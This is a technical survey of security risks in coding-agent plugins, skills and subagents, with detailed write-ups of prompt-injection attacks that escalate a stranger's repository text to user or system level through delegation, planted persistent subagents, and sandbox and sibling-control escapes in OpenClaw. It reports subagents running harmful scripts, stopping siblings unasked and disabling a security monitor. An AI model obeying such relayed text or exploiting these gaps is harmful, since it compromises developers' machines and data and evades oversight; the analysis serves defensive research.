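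Benchmarks of this kind measure what happens once a malicious skill exists, and give little evidence of how common such skills are in public registries. But attackers do publish them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) cites an analysis of ClawHavoc, a large campaign to poison the skill marketplace of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent.

### Limits on subagents from plugins

When Claude Code loads a subagent from a plugin, it ignores the "hooks", "mcpServers" and "permissionMode" fields in the subagent's definition. The subagent therefore cannot run its own hooks, connect to its own MCP server or choose a more permissive mode than its parent's. Ignoring "permissionMode" matters most in Manual mode, where other subagents can use their own setting.

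The same plugin can still ship hooks and servers for the whole session, and Anthropic directs plugin authors to do so. These hooks and servers apply whenever the plugin is enabled, which is more often than if they belonged to one subagent. The restriction does keep executable parts out of files that look like prose, so a reviewer can find them in the places reserved for hooks and servers. It also stops someone who can edit only a subagent's file from adding a program to it.

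Even with the restriction, the author still controls the system prompt and the tool list. A malicious author can omit the list to give the subagent the full set of tools. Anthropic also suggests that users who need the ignored fields copy the file into their own or their project's subagent folder. Claude Code then treats the copied definition as the user's own and applies all three fields.

If two subagents have the same name, Claude Code prefers the organisation's definition, then one given at launch, then the project's, then the user's personal one, and finally a plugin's. A plugin therefore cannot replace a developer's trusted code reviewer by shipping another with the same name. But because the parent agent chooses subagents by description, a plugin can still offer a reviewer with a different name and a more attractive description.

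A repository gives an attacker more control over subagents than a plugin does. A project's subagent takes priority over a developer's personal one with the same name, and a project subagent named Explore can replace the built-in research subagent. For skills, a personal skill takes priority over the project's, but a project skill can still replace one that comes with Claude Code.

### Workspace trust

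When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. This protects against configuration that comes with a repository. Until the developer accepts, Claude Code ignores the project's rules that let tools run without asking. It also skips the hooks and new MCP servers defined in the project's subagent files. Project rules that deny actions apply immediately, since they can only reduce access.

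Workspace trust does not cover the "allowed-tools" field of a skill, so a skill in a repository can approve a shell command before the developer trusts the folder, which the repository's settings file cannot do. Anthropic warns about this and advises developers to check the field before running Claude Code in a repository. Subagents from an untrusted folder can also run, though without their hooks, so their system prompts reach the model.

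Automated runs are less protected. Companies often run Claude Code from a script, for example to review each proposed change, and the trust question never appears because no one is there to answer it. Claude Code then trusts the hooks in the project's settings files, but not those in its subagent files. If the script opens a stranger's version of the repository, that stranger's hooks can run on the company's machine. Anthropic provides a "bare" start option that ignores the project's hooks, skills, subagents and plugins, but whoever writes the script has to choose it.

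Claude Code also records the developer's decision to trust a repository for that repository's location on disk, so the decision covers any subagent file that a later update adds. A developer who inspected the project before accepting it has not inspected the new file.

Mistral AI, a French AI company, uses a stricter rule for its coding agent Vibe. Vibe loads a project's subagents, skills, plugins and standing instructions only from folders the user has explicitly trusted. Until then, it loads neither the text of these files nor their permissions. The trust dialog lists the files it has found but does not analyse them, so the user still has to judge whether they are safe.

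None of this helps with a plugin from a marketplace, because installing the plugin is itself the decision to trust it.

### Scanning, signing and pinning

A registry could scan every skill before listing it. *MalSkillBench* tests scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The malicious ones carry their attack in code, in instructions or in both, and their behaviour was verified by running them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that static scanners, which inspect files without running them or using a language model, found only 21% to 35% of the instruction-based attacks. Detectors based on language models found up to 98%.

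The static scanners' result is unsurprising, since a harmful sentence in a skill can look like any other instruction, without the recognisable patterns of harmful code. Scanning for instructions where only data belongs doesn't help either, because a skill consists of instructions.

A detection rate of 98% is useful, but the number of false alarms matters too. Schmotz and colleagues asked language models to judge whether skills were safe. The models accepted between 88% and 99% of the unmodified skills, so they wrongly rejected 1% to 12%. Let r be the share of malicious skills that a detector finds, f the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags, and p the share of all skills that are malicious. The share of flagged skills that are truly malicious is then:

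$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of which are malicious, a detector that finds 98% of the malicious skills misses two. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless skills, about half of the flagged skills are malicious. If it wrongly flags 12%, it raises 1,188 false alarms, and only about 8% of the flagged skills are malicious. These rates come from different detectors, but the example shows why a registry might struggle to reject everything its scanner flags.

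Models also had trouble using context. When Schmotz and colleagues supplied a policy that explicitly permitted the inserted action, most of the models still rejected the skill. A registry has even less context, since it has no record of which servers a future user's company has approved. It can catch plainly harmful instructions, but when the harm depends on context, somebody has to check the action where the agent runs.

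A digital signature shows who released a package and that nobody has changed it since. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, published by the software company Red Hat, Kapner (2026) finds "no centralized vetting, no code signing, no runtime sandboxing" in the plugin marketplace. The claim about vetting is too broad, since Anthropic's community marketplace screens submissions automatically. Claude Code also checks identity in a limited way, accepting the names of Anthropic's own marketplaces only if the catalogue comes from Anthropic's GitHub account.

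Signatures would make it harder to alter a package on its way to the user. They would not stop a malicious author, who can sign their own work, or an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's signing key. They also would not help if an honest maintainer accepted a harmful change and then signed the release.

Version pinning is the best defence against a later compromise of a plugin's repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, a marketplace's entry for a plugin can name a branch, a tag or the 40-character identifier of one exact commit in that repository. If the entry gives none of these, Claude Code uses the default branch, whose contents change whenever the maintainer updates it. Someone who controls the repository can also move a tag to different files. A commit identifier depends on the files, so an attacker who takes over the repository cannot change what that identifier delivers.

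Pinning has weaknesses. If the pinned version is malicious, every user gets it. The pin is in the marketplace's catalogue, so an attacker who controls the catalogue can change the pin. Pinning covers only the plugin's files, not the tool descriptions that a remote MCP server sends or the web pages that a subagent reads. It also delays security fixes until somebody updates the pin.

If the developer in the running example pins the documentation plugin to a version that a colleague has read in full, a later takeover of the plugin's repository does not affect the subagent's system prompt. The attacker can still publish a web page about the software library and wait for the subagent to fetch it.

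## Why might a subagent obey text that its parent refused?

Developers train language models to give text on a web page less weight than the same text from the user. This training is one of the main defences against indirect prompt injection, and it relies on labels that the harness attaches to each piece of text. When a parent copies text from a file into a subagent's task, the label on that text changes, and the subagent may treat a stranger's words as its user's request.

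### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Operating systems had long since solved this problem by giving programs different levels of access. Wallace and colleagues proposed an equivalent for models, in which the more privileged instruction takes priority when two conflict. They used artificial examples of conflicting instructions to teach GPT-3.5 a hierarchy with three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the first attempt to train such a hierarchy into a model.

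OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to the instructions of the developer who built the application, then to those of the user. Tool output and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. The model should ignore any instruction in tool output unless someone with authority has told the model to follow it, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the steps on a particular page.

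Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should trust Anthropic, then the business or developer deploying it, then the user, in roughly that order, though users have some protections that the deploying business can't remove. It should also treat instructions in documents, search results and tool output as information, not as commands.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match its specification. The application, not the model, sets the role of each message. For a coding agent, the application is the harness.

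He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, sorted the text that six coding harnesses give their models into three instruction levels.

| Instruction level | Text that harnesses place there |
| :- | :- |
| System | System prompts, including those of custom subagents; names and descriptions of installed skills; project instruction files in Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode |
| User | The user's messages; tasks sent to subagents; the body of a skill in use; project instruction files in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI |
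| Tool | Files, search results and command output that the agent reads |

The system level covers any text that can constrain an ordinary user request, including some that ranks below the harness's core prompt. The table also shows that harnesses can rank the same file differently. AGENTS.md, a project file similar to CLAUDE.md, ranks with the user's messages in Codex and above them in OpenCode.

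### How delegation changes the label

Suppose the developer in the running example asks the main agent to set up and run a sample project from an unfamiliar repository. An attacker wrote the project's setup notes, and one step runs a harmful script. When the main agent opens the notes, the harness adds them to its context as tool output. A well-trained model may then inspect the script and refuse to run it.

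But the main agent may hand the setup to a general-purpose subagent and copy the step into its delegation message. The harness opens a new conversation and puts that message where a user's request would go. The subagent sees a short, ordinary request to run a script, and nothing in its context shows that the request came from a stranger's file.

He and colleagues call this instruction privilege escalation. Let P(c) be the level at which a text c first reaches the agent, and let H(c) be the level at which the harness later presents it to a model. Escalation has occurred when

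$$H(c) > P(c), \quad \text{where tool} < \text{user} < \text{system}.$$

In the example, P(c) is tool and H(c) is user. The definition covers only the text's standing, so a text can rise a level even if no model acts on it.

Some older attacks also exploit the hierarchy. They try to pass off the attacker's text as a user's message by imitating the markers of one. A model can learn to spot the imitation, but that doesn't help after delegation, because the harness itself has given the text a genuine user label.

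An old computer security rule, "no write up", forbids a low-trust source from writing into a high-trust place. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* applies the rule to language models, so that tool output may not override the rules above it. Training can teach a model to respect this within one conversation, but delegation involves two. The parent reads text as tool output, and anything it copies into the subagent's task arrives at the user level. Neither the parent's training nor the subagent's covers this copying.

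Vendors have a good reason to give a parent's message this much authority, since a subagent that treated its task as mere information would have nothing to do. Anthropic states explicitly that when one instance of Claude directs others, it counts as the operator or user for each of them, while the reports they send back count only as information. The user label therefore correctly identifies who has authority over the subagent, but it omits who first wrote the words, and the hierarchy can't protect against injection without that information.

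Under OpenAI's rules, a model that is unsure where an instruction came from should ask the user before doing anything consequential. But a subagent that receives what looks like a direct request has little reason to doubt it, and ordinary subagents in Claude Code don't have the tool for asking the user questions. OpenAI also requires an agent that delegates to make sure its subagents stay within the limits the user agreed to, but a subagent can't tell whether its parent has done so.

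He and colleagues argue that the attack can succeed even if every component behaves as its makers intended. This argument is convincing for the subagent but less convincing for the parent. In their experiments, text in the repository prompted the parent to delegate, and OpenAI's specification forbids starting subagents unless an instruction with authority explicitly permits it. But the user had asked for the project to be set up, which normally involves following its setup notes. If the parent made an error, it was letting a file influence how it divided up the work. That looks far less dangerous than running a harmful script, so a model trained to look for harm may well allow it.

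### Measuring the effect of delegation

He and colleagues first tried a single case with Codex and GPT-5.5. The repository contained a server with a back door, plainly visible in the source code, that let anyone on the network run commands on the machine. When the main agent found an instruction in a repository file to start the server, it read the code, recognised the danger and refused. When it passed the same job to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

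They then ran a larger experiment on six harnesses. In each test, the agent had to configure and launch a simple to-do application from an attacker-controlled repository. The attacker had 13 possible objectives. Four involved stealing data or credentials, three tampering with the machine's connections or running untrusted software, four deleting or disabling things or misusing the machine, and two gaining lasting remote control.

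Two restrictions made the results easier to interpret. All the attacker's text had to enter as tool output, and the harmful code had to be readable, undisguised Python, so a model that ran the code could have learned what it did by reading it.

For comparison, the researchers tested three known attacks that leave the text at the tool level. One presents the harmful step as a required check, another imitates the model's reasoning, and the third imitates the markers of a user message. They allowed up to ten attempts for each attack and for each objective in the delegation tests. The table shows the results with unrestricted execution, where the harness ran the model's tool calls without further review.

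| Harness and model | Objectives achieved by the best tool-level attack | Objectives achieved through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
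| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The forged messages were the least effective. Every model identified the imitation of its own reasoning as an injection, and the imitated user markers worked only on Gemini CLI, where they achieved three objectives. Automatic permission reviewers, which judge an action partly by what the user appears to have asked for, did not reliably stop the delegation attacks.

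The last column is more informative than the perfect scores beside it. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With p at 31.7%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 98%. A harness that resists two attacks out of three will therefore look almost as weak as one that resists none if we only measure whether each objective was ever achieved. The per-attempt rates show that Codex resisted none of the attempts, while Claude Code resisted most of them.

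They also give a better idea of the risk to one developer, who may open a hostile repository only once. An attacker whose repository many people open gets many attempts, and for that attacker 31.7% is a high rate. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 41 attempts, of which 13 succeeded. Claude Code needed an average of 3.15 attempts per objective. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 20% to 47%.

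In those 41 attempts, Claude Code's parent agent delegated the harmful task 13 times, and the subagent carried it out every time, so all of the protection came from the parent. Across the six harnesses, the reported averages work out to 81 delegated tasks, of which subagents completed 78. Subagents in Gemini CLI, Kimi and OpenCode occasionally inspected the script and asked for confirmation instead of running it.

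The ranking of harnesses is less certain than it looks in the table. Claude Code tended to refuse the method the researchers used to trigger delegation in the other harnesses, so they used a different one for it. A third method might have produced a different order. The researchers also tested each harness with only one model, so OpenCode's result may be due more to DeepSeek's model than to OpenCode itself.

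### How much does the label explain?

He and colleagues attribute the different responses of parent and subagent to the label. The experiment supports this only in part, because delegation changes more than the label. In the Codex case, the parent had explored the repository and read the server's code before it refused, while the subagent started with an empty conversation and a brief order. The subagent may have obeyed because the order was labeled as coming from a user, because it never looked at the code, or because a brief order seems less suspicious than a file containing instructions for an agent.

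In one incident, a Claude Code subagent ran a script that deleted the application's database, then warned that the database was gone and asked whether this was intended. He et al. present this as a case of a model following a user-level instruction despite recognising the harm. But the warning came after the deletion, so the subagent may have understood the script only once it had run. Similarly, models often ran a script without reading it in Schmotz et al.'s tests of malicious skills.

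A cleaner test would give two subagents the same task and background, labeling the task as a user's request for one and as quoted file content for the other. Until someone runs that test, the results show that delegation as a whole makes harmful actions much more likely, but not how much of the increase comes from the label. The danger to a developer is the same either way, but the cause matters to a harness designer because a provenance label would help a subagent that trusts its user too much and would do less for one that doesn't read the scripts it runs.

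Other studies also give reason to doubt that models follow labels strictly. *IHEval*, cited by He et al., found that models performed worse when instructions at different levels conflicted. *Control Illusion*, which they also cite, found that separating roles was often not enough to make models respect the order of priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that a model may infer who is speaking from the style of a text and not from its true source. So a label affects how likely a model is to obey a text, but the text's style and plausibility matter too.

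### When the text becomes a system prompt

A delegated task ends when the subagent finishes, but the attack lasts longer if the attacker's text becomes the system prompt of a custom subagent that the harness keeps on disk. The text then rises two levels in the instruction hierarchy, from tool to system, and the harness loads it whenever the parent calls that subagent, even after a restart.

The attacker first uses a delegated task to install the subagent, along with instructions that lead the parent to choose it. With unrestricted execution, installation succeeded in every trial on Gemini CLI and OpenCode and in 84.6% of trials on Kimi. Later, the user makes a harmless request to start the to-do application's server. The parent passes the request to the planted subagent, which alters the server's code so that starting it also triggers the attack. By then the user may have forgotten the repository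 that the text came from.

He and colleagues tested the second stage with two kinds of system prompt. One stated the harmful behaviour openly, which showed whether a model would still carry it out. The other didn't state it. These are the results with unrestricted execution.

| Harness | Objectives achieved, harm stated | Objectives achieved, harm not stated | Success per attempt, harm not stated |
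| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 86.7% |
| Codex | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 65.0% |
| Kimi | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 86.7% |
| OpenCode | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 86.7% |

When the prompt stated the harm, the models differed widely. OpenCode's subagent, running DeepSeek's model, followed the prompt in all 13 cases, and in one of them added code that disabled a security monitor without warning. These results are better evidence than the delegation results that an instruction's standing affects whether a subagent obeys it, because here the subagent's prompt contained the harmful instruction. Codex and Kimi each achieved none of the objectives under the tool-level attacks, but seven when the attack came through the system prompt.

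Claude Code's subagent refused every time. It treated the change as unrelated to its task of starting a server, but did not explicitly call the instruction malicious. A high instruction level therefore doesn't guarantee obedience, and a model that compares its instructions with its task can resist even its own system prompt. The same model complied in 13 of 15 attempts when the prompt no longer stated the harm, so this resistance depends on the harm being stated.

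The per-attempt rates cover only the second stage. If the two stages are independent, an installation rate of 84.6% and a success rate of 86.7% on Kimi, for example, give about 73% for the whole sequence.

Harnesses can also relabel text without any subagent. Some let an agent store a goal to keep pursuing, or schedule a task for later, and then send the stored text back to the model as a user message. If the agent took that text from a file, the text moves from the tool level to the user level, possibly hours after the agent read it. He et al. tested Codex's stored goals and Claude Code's scheduled tasks with unrestricted execution, and achieved all 13 objectives with each. The underlying fault is therefore in how harnesses rebuild a model's context, and delegation is one common case where it occurs.

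### Relabelling in other harnesses

A separate study, *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), found the same fault more widely when it examined 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. It looked for text that rises to a more trusted role, and for text that spreads from one session to a whole project or to all of a user's projects. An attacker who plants a custom subagent achieves both.

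Their analysis tool first placed an instruction in a low-trust source and checked whether the agent copied it into a more trusted one. It then deleted the original, restarted the agent with an unrelated request, and checked whether the copied instruction loaded and whether the agent followed it. The instructions were harmless, such as including a certain phrase in the reply. Li and colleagues report 282 vulnerable context sources across the 12 harnesses, counting the same kind of file separately for each scope it can load from. The total measures where text can come to be treated as more trusted, not how often a model would then do harm.

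In some of their cases, no model has to copy anything. The version of Claude Code they tested placed the repository's five most recent commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to their changes, in the system-level part of the context at launch. Kimi's built-in subagent for exploring code also starts with recent commit messages, but at the user level. Like the comments a skill can insert into a subagent's task, these messages may come from strangers, since anyone can propose a change to a public project.

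Seven of the 12 harnesses put skill names and descriptions in the highest role. This fits Schmotz and colleagues' finding that one sentence in a skill's description removed most of the benefit of a security warning.

Li et al. reported their attacks to the makers of all 12 harnesses, and new versions of Codex and Gemini CLI include mitigations. He et al. tested later versions of both products than Li et al. did, and attacks through delegation still worked. If those versions already had the mitigations, the mitigations did not cover this route. He et al. mention no vendor response to their results, and nobody appears to have published a retest. Several models that He et al. used, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, now have successors, which may be better or worse at questioning a delegated task.

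### What this means for plugins and skills

He and colleagues deliberately left plugins out. Every attack began in an ordinary repository file, and they did not allow the attacker to supply a skill or subagent that the harness would load automatically. They describe how a planted skill would gain authority, with its description at the system level and its body at the user level, but they did not test such an attack.

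The exclusion made the attacker's job harder. In the experiments, an attacker had to get text from the tool level to a higher one, whereas a plugin's author starts at the higher level because the harness loads the plugin's subagent definition as a system prompt. The second stage of the lasting attack is therefore the closest available evidence on malicious subagent definitions. It suggests that a definition that openly describes harm will fail with some models and succeed with others, and that one that doesn't will usually succeed. The match is inexact because the planted subagent replaced a built-in one, whereas in Claude Code the parent has to choose a plugin's subagent based on its description.

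A plugin can contribute to the problem even if its author meant no harm and wrote nothing that a reviewer would object to. If its instructions encourage the main agent to delegate setup steps or copy material from project files into tasks, the agent may pass a subagent malicious text that a stranger put in one of those files.

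## How far do inherited privileges widen the damage?

Inherited privileges increase the damage when they give a subagent access that its task doesn't need. The size of the increase also depends on where the attack starts and how many agents the attacker's text reaches.

### Full inheritance and attenuation compared

Let P be the set of everything the parent can do, including the files, accounts and keys it can use, and let T be the set of things the subagent's task needs. With full inheritance, the subagent's access C equals its parent's. With attenuation, it is the overlap between the parent's access and the task's needs:

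$$C_{\text{full}} = P, \qquad C_{\text{attenuated}} = P \cap T$$

An attacker who controls only the subagent gains the difference, everything in P that is not in T, from full inheritance.

If the attacker's text reaches several agents, the blast radius B is the union of their access:

$$B = \bigcup_{i \in R} A_i$$

Here R is the set of agents the text reaches, and Aᵢ is the access of agent i. This is a worst case, in which every agent that receives the text obeys it. An action that two agents can both take counts only once.

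The table applies the comparison to the documentation subagent, assuming that its parent can use everything listed.

| Inherited action | Needed for the task? | What an attacker could do with it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read repository files | Yes | Learn the source code and any keys stored with it |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | Send what the subagent has read to an outside server |
| Edit files | No | Add a back door to the program |
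| Run shell commands | No | Use keys held in environment variables, read files outside the repository, install software |
| Push code | No | Deliver the altered program to colleagues |
| Use connected services | No | Read or change company data through the developer's accounts |

Attenuation removes the last four rows, which include every direct way to change something. The first two rows are still enough to leak the source code. A company that worries mainly about secrecy therefore gains less from attenuation than one that worries about tampering.

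Defining the task's needs more precisely could help more. The subagent needs to fetch pages only from the library's documentation site, and it doesn't need to read files that hold keys. But a Claude Code tool list can't set limits that specific.

Restricting the privileges a subagent inherits works best for narrow jobs such as looking something up or summarising. It helps less when a subagent has to find out why a build fails, because that subagent may need the shell, the network and permission to edit almost any file, and nobody can list its needs precisely in advance.

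### Twenty subagents

Suppose the main agent starts 20 subagents to study 20 libraries, and each one reads a different page containing planted instructions and has a 2% chance of obeying them. The formula for repeated attempts on one harness applies here, with the number of subagents that can push code in place of the number of attempts. The chance of at least one harmful push is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, if all 20 can push code, and 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, if only two can.

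These figures assume that the subagents respond independently. That assumption fails if all 20 read the same page, because copies of one model with similar prompts are likely to react similarly. In the extreme case, either all of them follow the injected instructions or none do, and the chance of a harmful push is 2% whether 20 subagents can push or only two.

The average number of harmful pushes is 0.4 if all 20 subagents can push and 0.04 if only two can. This tenfold reduction holds even when every subagent reads the same page, because the average doesn't depend on whether the subagents are compromised independently. The reduction matters if each push does separate damage, for instance to a different project. If one bad push to one repository is enough for the attacker, pushes by the other 19 subagents add little damage.

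Restricting the number of subagents that can push also helps less when attacks work often. If each subagent independently has a 30% chance of obeying an injected instruction, the chance of at least one harmful push is 99.9% when 20 subagents can push and 51% when only two can. It is safer if the two subagents with push access never read untrusted pages, because an attacker would then have to reach them through another agent.

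### If the parent is already compromised

A good objection to treating inheritance as a security problem is that an attacker who already controls the parent gains no authority from a child with equal or lesser rights. In the notation above, if C lies within P, the union of P and C is P. For example, a compromised main agent that can push code can do so without a subagent.

OpenClaw's developers apply similar reasoning to plugins, and their security policy trusts an installed plugin as much as any other code running on the machine. A valid security report has to show that an attacker crossed a boundary, such as a sandbox or an allowlist, and not merely that a trusted plugin behaved maliciously. Under this policy, a malicious plugin that starts a subagent with full rights has crossed no boundary, because the plugin's author already had those rights. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), an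 advisory about sandboxed parent agents that disclosed a folder's location to their subagents, restates the policy.

That description fits the plugin's author, but not a stranger who writes a web page that the plugin's subagent reads. The stranger has no access to the developer's machine until the subagent obeys the page, and then gains all of the subagent's access. Developers often delegate reading to subagents, so a subagent may well be the first agent to see the stranger's text. When that subagent needed few privileges for its task, most of the damage comes from the extra ones it inherited.

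Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* describes a command in Hermes, its open-source agent, that starts a "full-privilege" subagent to review recent work, such as a proposed code change. The subagent has the terminal, browser and file tools, so it can run the code instead of judging it from a summary. But if it only has to report its findings, it doesn't need to be able to change the original files. If the proposed change contains a stranger's text, any malicious instructions in it reach an agent that can alter those files.

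### When a child can do more than its parent

A child can also have more access than its parent, which the objection assumes never happens. Because of a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.1, a sandboxed agent could start an unsandboxed child under a different agent's configuration. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.7 out of 10, in *CVE-2026-32048* (2026). The flaw affected only installations that mixed sandboxed and unsandboxed agents and let one start the other, according to GCVE's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026). OpenClaw now blocks sandboxed agents from starting unsandboxed children.

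GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) describes another way out of the sandbox. OpenClaw can run outside agents, such as Claude Code, through a connection called the Agent Client Protocol. A sandboxed session could use that connection to start an agent directly on the host machine. OpenClaw's developers fixed this flaw too.

In both cases, the child inherited too little because the parent's sandbox didn't apply to it. A harness that reduced all inheritance could make such flaws more common. A child should automatically inherit its parent's restrictions but receive only the permissions its task needs.

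An attacker can also gain access through a sibling, another child of the same parent. Before version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw's lowest-level subagents kept a tool for controlling other subagents. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* explains that OpenClaw checked each request against what the parent was allowed to control, rather than what the requesting subagent had started. A sandboxed worker with few privileges could therefore stop a sibling or give it new directions. NVD's *CVE-2026-32915 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that this could lead to actions under broader tool policies than the worker's own. An attacker who controlled the worker could thus reach tools that the worker had not inherited, by directing a sibling that had them. Hardy's compiler had the same fault, since it also acted on one party's request with another party's authority. The fix lets a subagent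 control only its own descendants.

Sometimes a user wants a child to have more authority than its parent. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* describes an agent that receives requests but may not run commands or edit files itself. The person who runs the system can name a coding agent that it may delegate this work to. The same coordinator arrangement caused trouble in OpenCode, but OpenClaw requires a separate grant for each coding agent. The grant lifts only the first agent's own tool bans, so any global or sandbox restriction still applies. The coding agent can start helpers of its own type under the same grant, but can't pass it to a third agent.

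The grant doesn't remove the weakness of that arrangement, but it shows in advance which agents an attacker could use. To see how much damage an attacker could do through any one agent, a reviewer can combine its access with that of every agent it may delegate to.

### Time and numbers

A child agent with exactly its parent's rights can still make an attack last longer and increase the number of agents carrying it out. The set of actions available to an attacker doesn't reflect either effect.

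Suppose the user notices that the main agent has read a malicious page and removes the page from its conversation. A subagent that copied the conversation earlier still has the text. Cai and colleagues express this with m(a) for the memory of parent a, and m(b) for the memory of a child b that starts at time t₀ with a full copy:

$$m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0}$$

Once a subagent has its copy of the main agent's memory, later changes to the original don't update the copy. Similarly, if a user tells the main agent to leave the payment code alone, subagents that are already running don't receive that instruction. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of such changes that each agent would check before acting.

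In Hermes, ordinary follow-up messages to the main agent don't interrupt its background children, so correcting the main agent after an attack isn't enough to stop them. Stopping or closing the session does interrupt them, and it also ends any agents they have started and are waiting for. Hermes also prevents children from writing to shared memory or scheduling later work, two obvious ways for an attack to outlast the session. But a child can hand up to three running processes to its parent, and those processes can continue after the child has finished.

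The number of agents grows quickly when subagents can start their own subagents. Hermes allows only one layer of subagents by default, but a user can raise the limit. Nous Research warns that three layers with three children each can produce 27 agents at the lowest level. If all 27 read an injected instruction and each independently has a 2% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is about 42%. Each additional agent is also one more that the user has to find and stop.

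Limits on the depth and number of subagents work only if subagents inherit them. Before version 2026.4.22, a restricted subagent in OpenClaw could start an outside agent that was exempt from both limits and from restrictions on which agents it could control. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) rates this flaw as low severity, with a score of 2.3.

### The model in *When Child Inherits*

In May 2026, Cai and colleagues published the most direct study of inheritance between agents. They ask what prevents harm from spreading once an attacker has compromised one agent. They assume that the user is honest and that the attacker doesn't start with control of the computer or its network.

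They model a group of agents as a tree. The main agent is the root, and a line connects each agent to every agent it has started. Each agent has a role, such as researcher or reporter, and the role determines which resources it needs. A memory setting determines how much of its parent's memory it should receive. Cai and colleagues then define three invariants, which are conditions that should hold however the agents behave:

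- A subagent receives only the part of its parent's memory that its memory setting allows.
- A subagent can use only the resources that its role needs.
- A subagent can terminate only agents that it started itself, though the main agent can terminate any of them.

The resource invariant is attenuation stated as a rule. If ρ(b) is the role of subagent b, and τ gives the resources a role needs, then

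$$\text{Access}(b) \subseteq \tau(\rho(b)).$$

The model also shows that if every new subagent copies its parent's entire memory, one injection into the main agent's memory reaches every descendant. This is certain only for agents that copy the whole conversation. A subagent that starts from a fixed prompt receives the planted text only if that prompt contains it. The result also doesn't establish whether the agents that receive the text will obey it.

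### Four demonstrations on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested the invariants on OpenClaw, which they ran in an isolated container with a private chat server. They mostly kept the default settings but turned on command-line access.

For the memory test, the researchers taught the main agent to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a certain word appeared in a message. They then had it start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they used the word in a message to the subagent, it read the file and reported the contents, although nobody had given it that instruction directly.

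The researchers had also changed the file after creating the subagent, and the subagent reported the new contents. They take this as a sign that the inherited memory was "live". A simpler explanation is that the subagent had a copy of the rule and opened the file when the rule applied. The demonstration is still good evidence that an instruction meant for one agent can control another agent whose task is unrelated.

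In the test of tool access, a subagent started with a task that didn't involve running commands. The researchers then told it to run a harmful program and make the program start whenever the user logged in. It did both, and the program ran again after a restart. OpenClaw didn't block any of these steps or ask the user about them. The result shows that access enabled for the whole system also reached a subagent whose task didn't require it. It doesn't show what OpenClaw allows by default, because the researchers had turned on command-line access themselves.

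The test of stale state used a file shared by two agents. The main agent had to check that the file was marked safe and record the result. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the marking to compromised. The main agent's record still listed the file as verified safe, and neither agent learned what the other had done.

This fault can occur whenever two programs share a file, even if neither started the other. The demonstration didn't test the argument that planted text survives in a child after the user removes it from the parent, because the outdated information was in the parent and nobody had tried to remove anything from it. That argument is sound wherever a child copies its parent's conversation.

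In the last demonstration, the main agent started two subagents that tracked the price of Bitcoin. One gave periodic reports in a chat, while the other updated the price every ten seconds. The researchers told the first to terminate the second, and it did so without asking the main agent.

Cai and colleagues attribute the sibling's termination to the subagent's reasoning rather than to a distinct tool call. But a model only produces text, so a tool or a harness command must have stopped the sibling, and a permission check at that point could have prevented it. They give OpenClaw's version as 3.13, presumably release 2026.3.13, which would be later than the fix meant to stop subagents from controlling their siblings. If so, either the fix didn't cover this type of subagent or the subagent found another route, perhaps through the command line.

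### How strong is this evidence?

Cai and colleagues don't report success rates for any of the four demonstrations. A reader can't tell whether a subagent complied on every attempt or on one in ten, so the 2% in the calculation above can't be based on their results.

The researchers also gave some of the crucial instructions directly. They taught the main agent its rule, told one subagent to run the program and told another to terminate its sibling. This is consistent with their assumption that an attacker already controls an agent, but it skips the hardest part of a real attack, which is getting an agent to follow planted text. A subagent that carries out a direct request in a chat might refuse the same request when it reads it on a web page. The demonstrations therefore show that OpenClaw lacked certain barriers, but they do not measure how often planted text would lead an agent to exploit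 those gaps.

He and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because they began every attack in their delegation experiments with text in a repository file and counted the attempts. But they used other harnesses and didn't compare subagents that had full access with those that had less. No experiment described here varies only the inherited privileges and measures the damage. The case for attenuation rests mainly on reasoning about access, which is strong because a subagent can't misuse a tool it can't reach.

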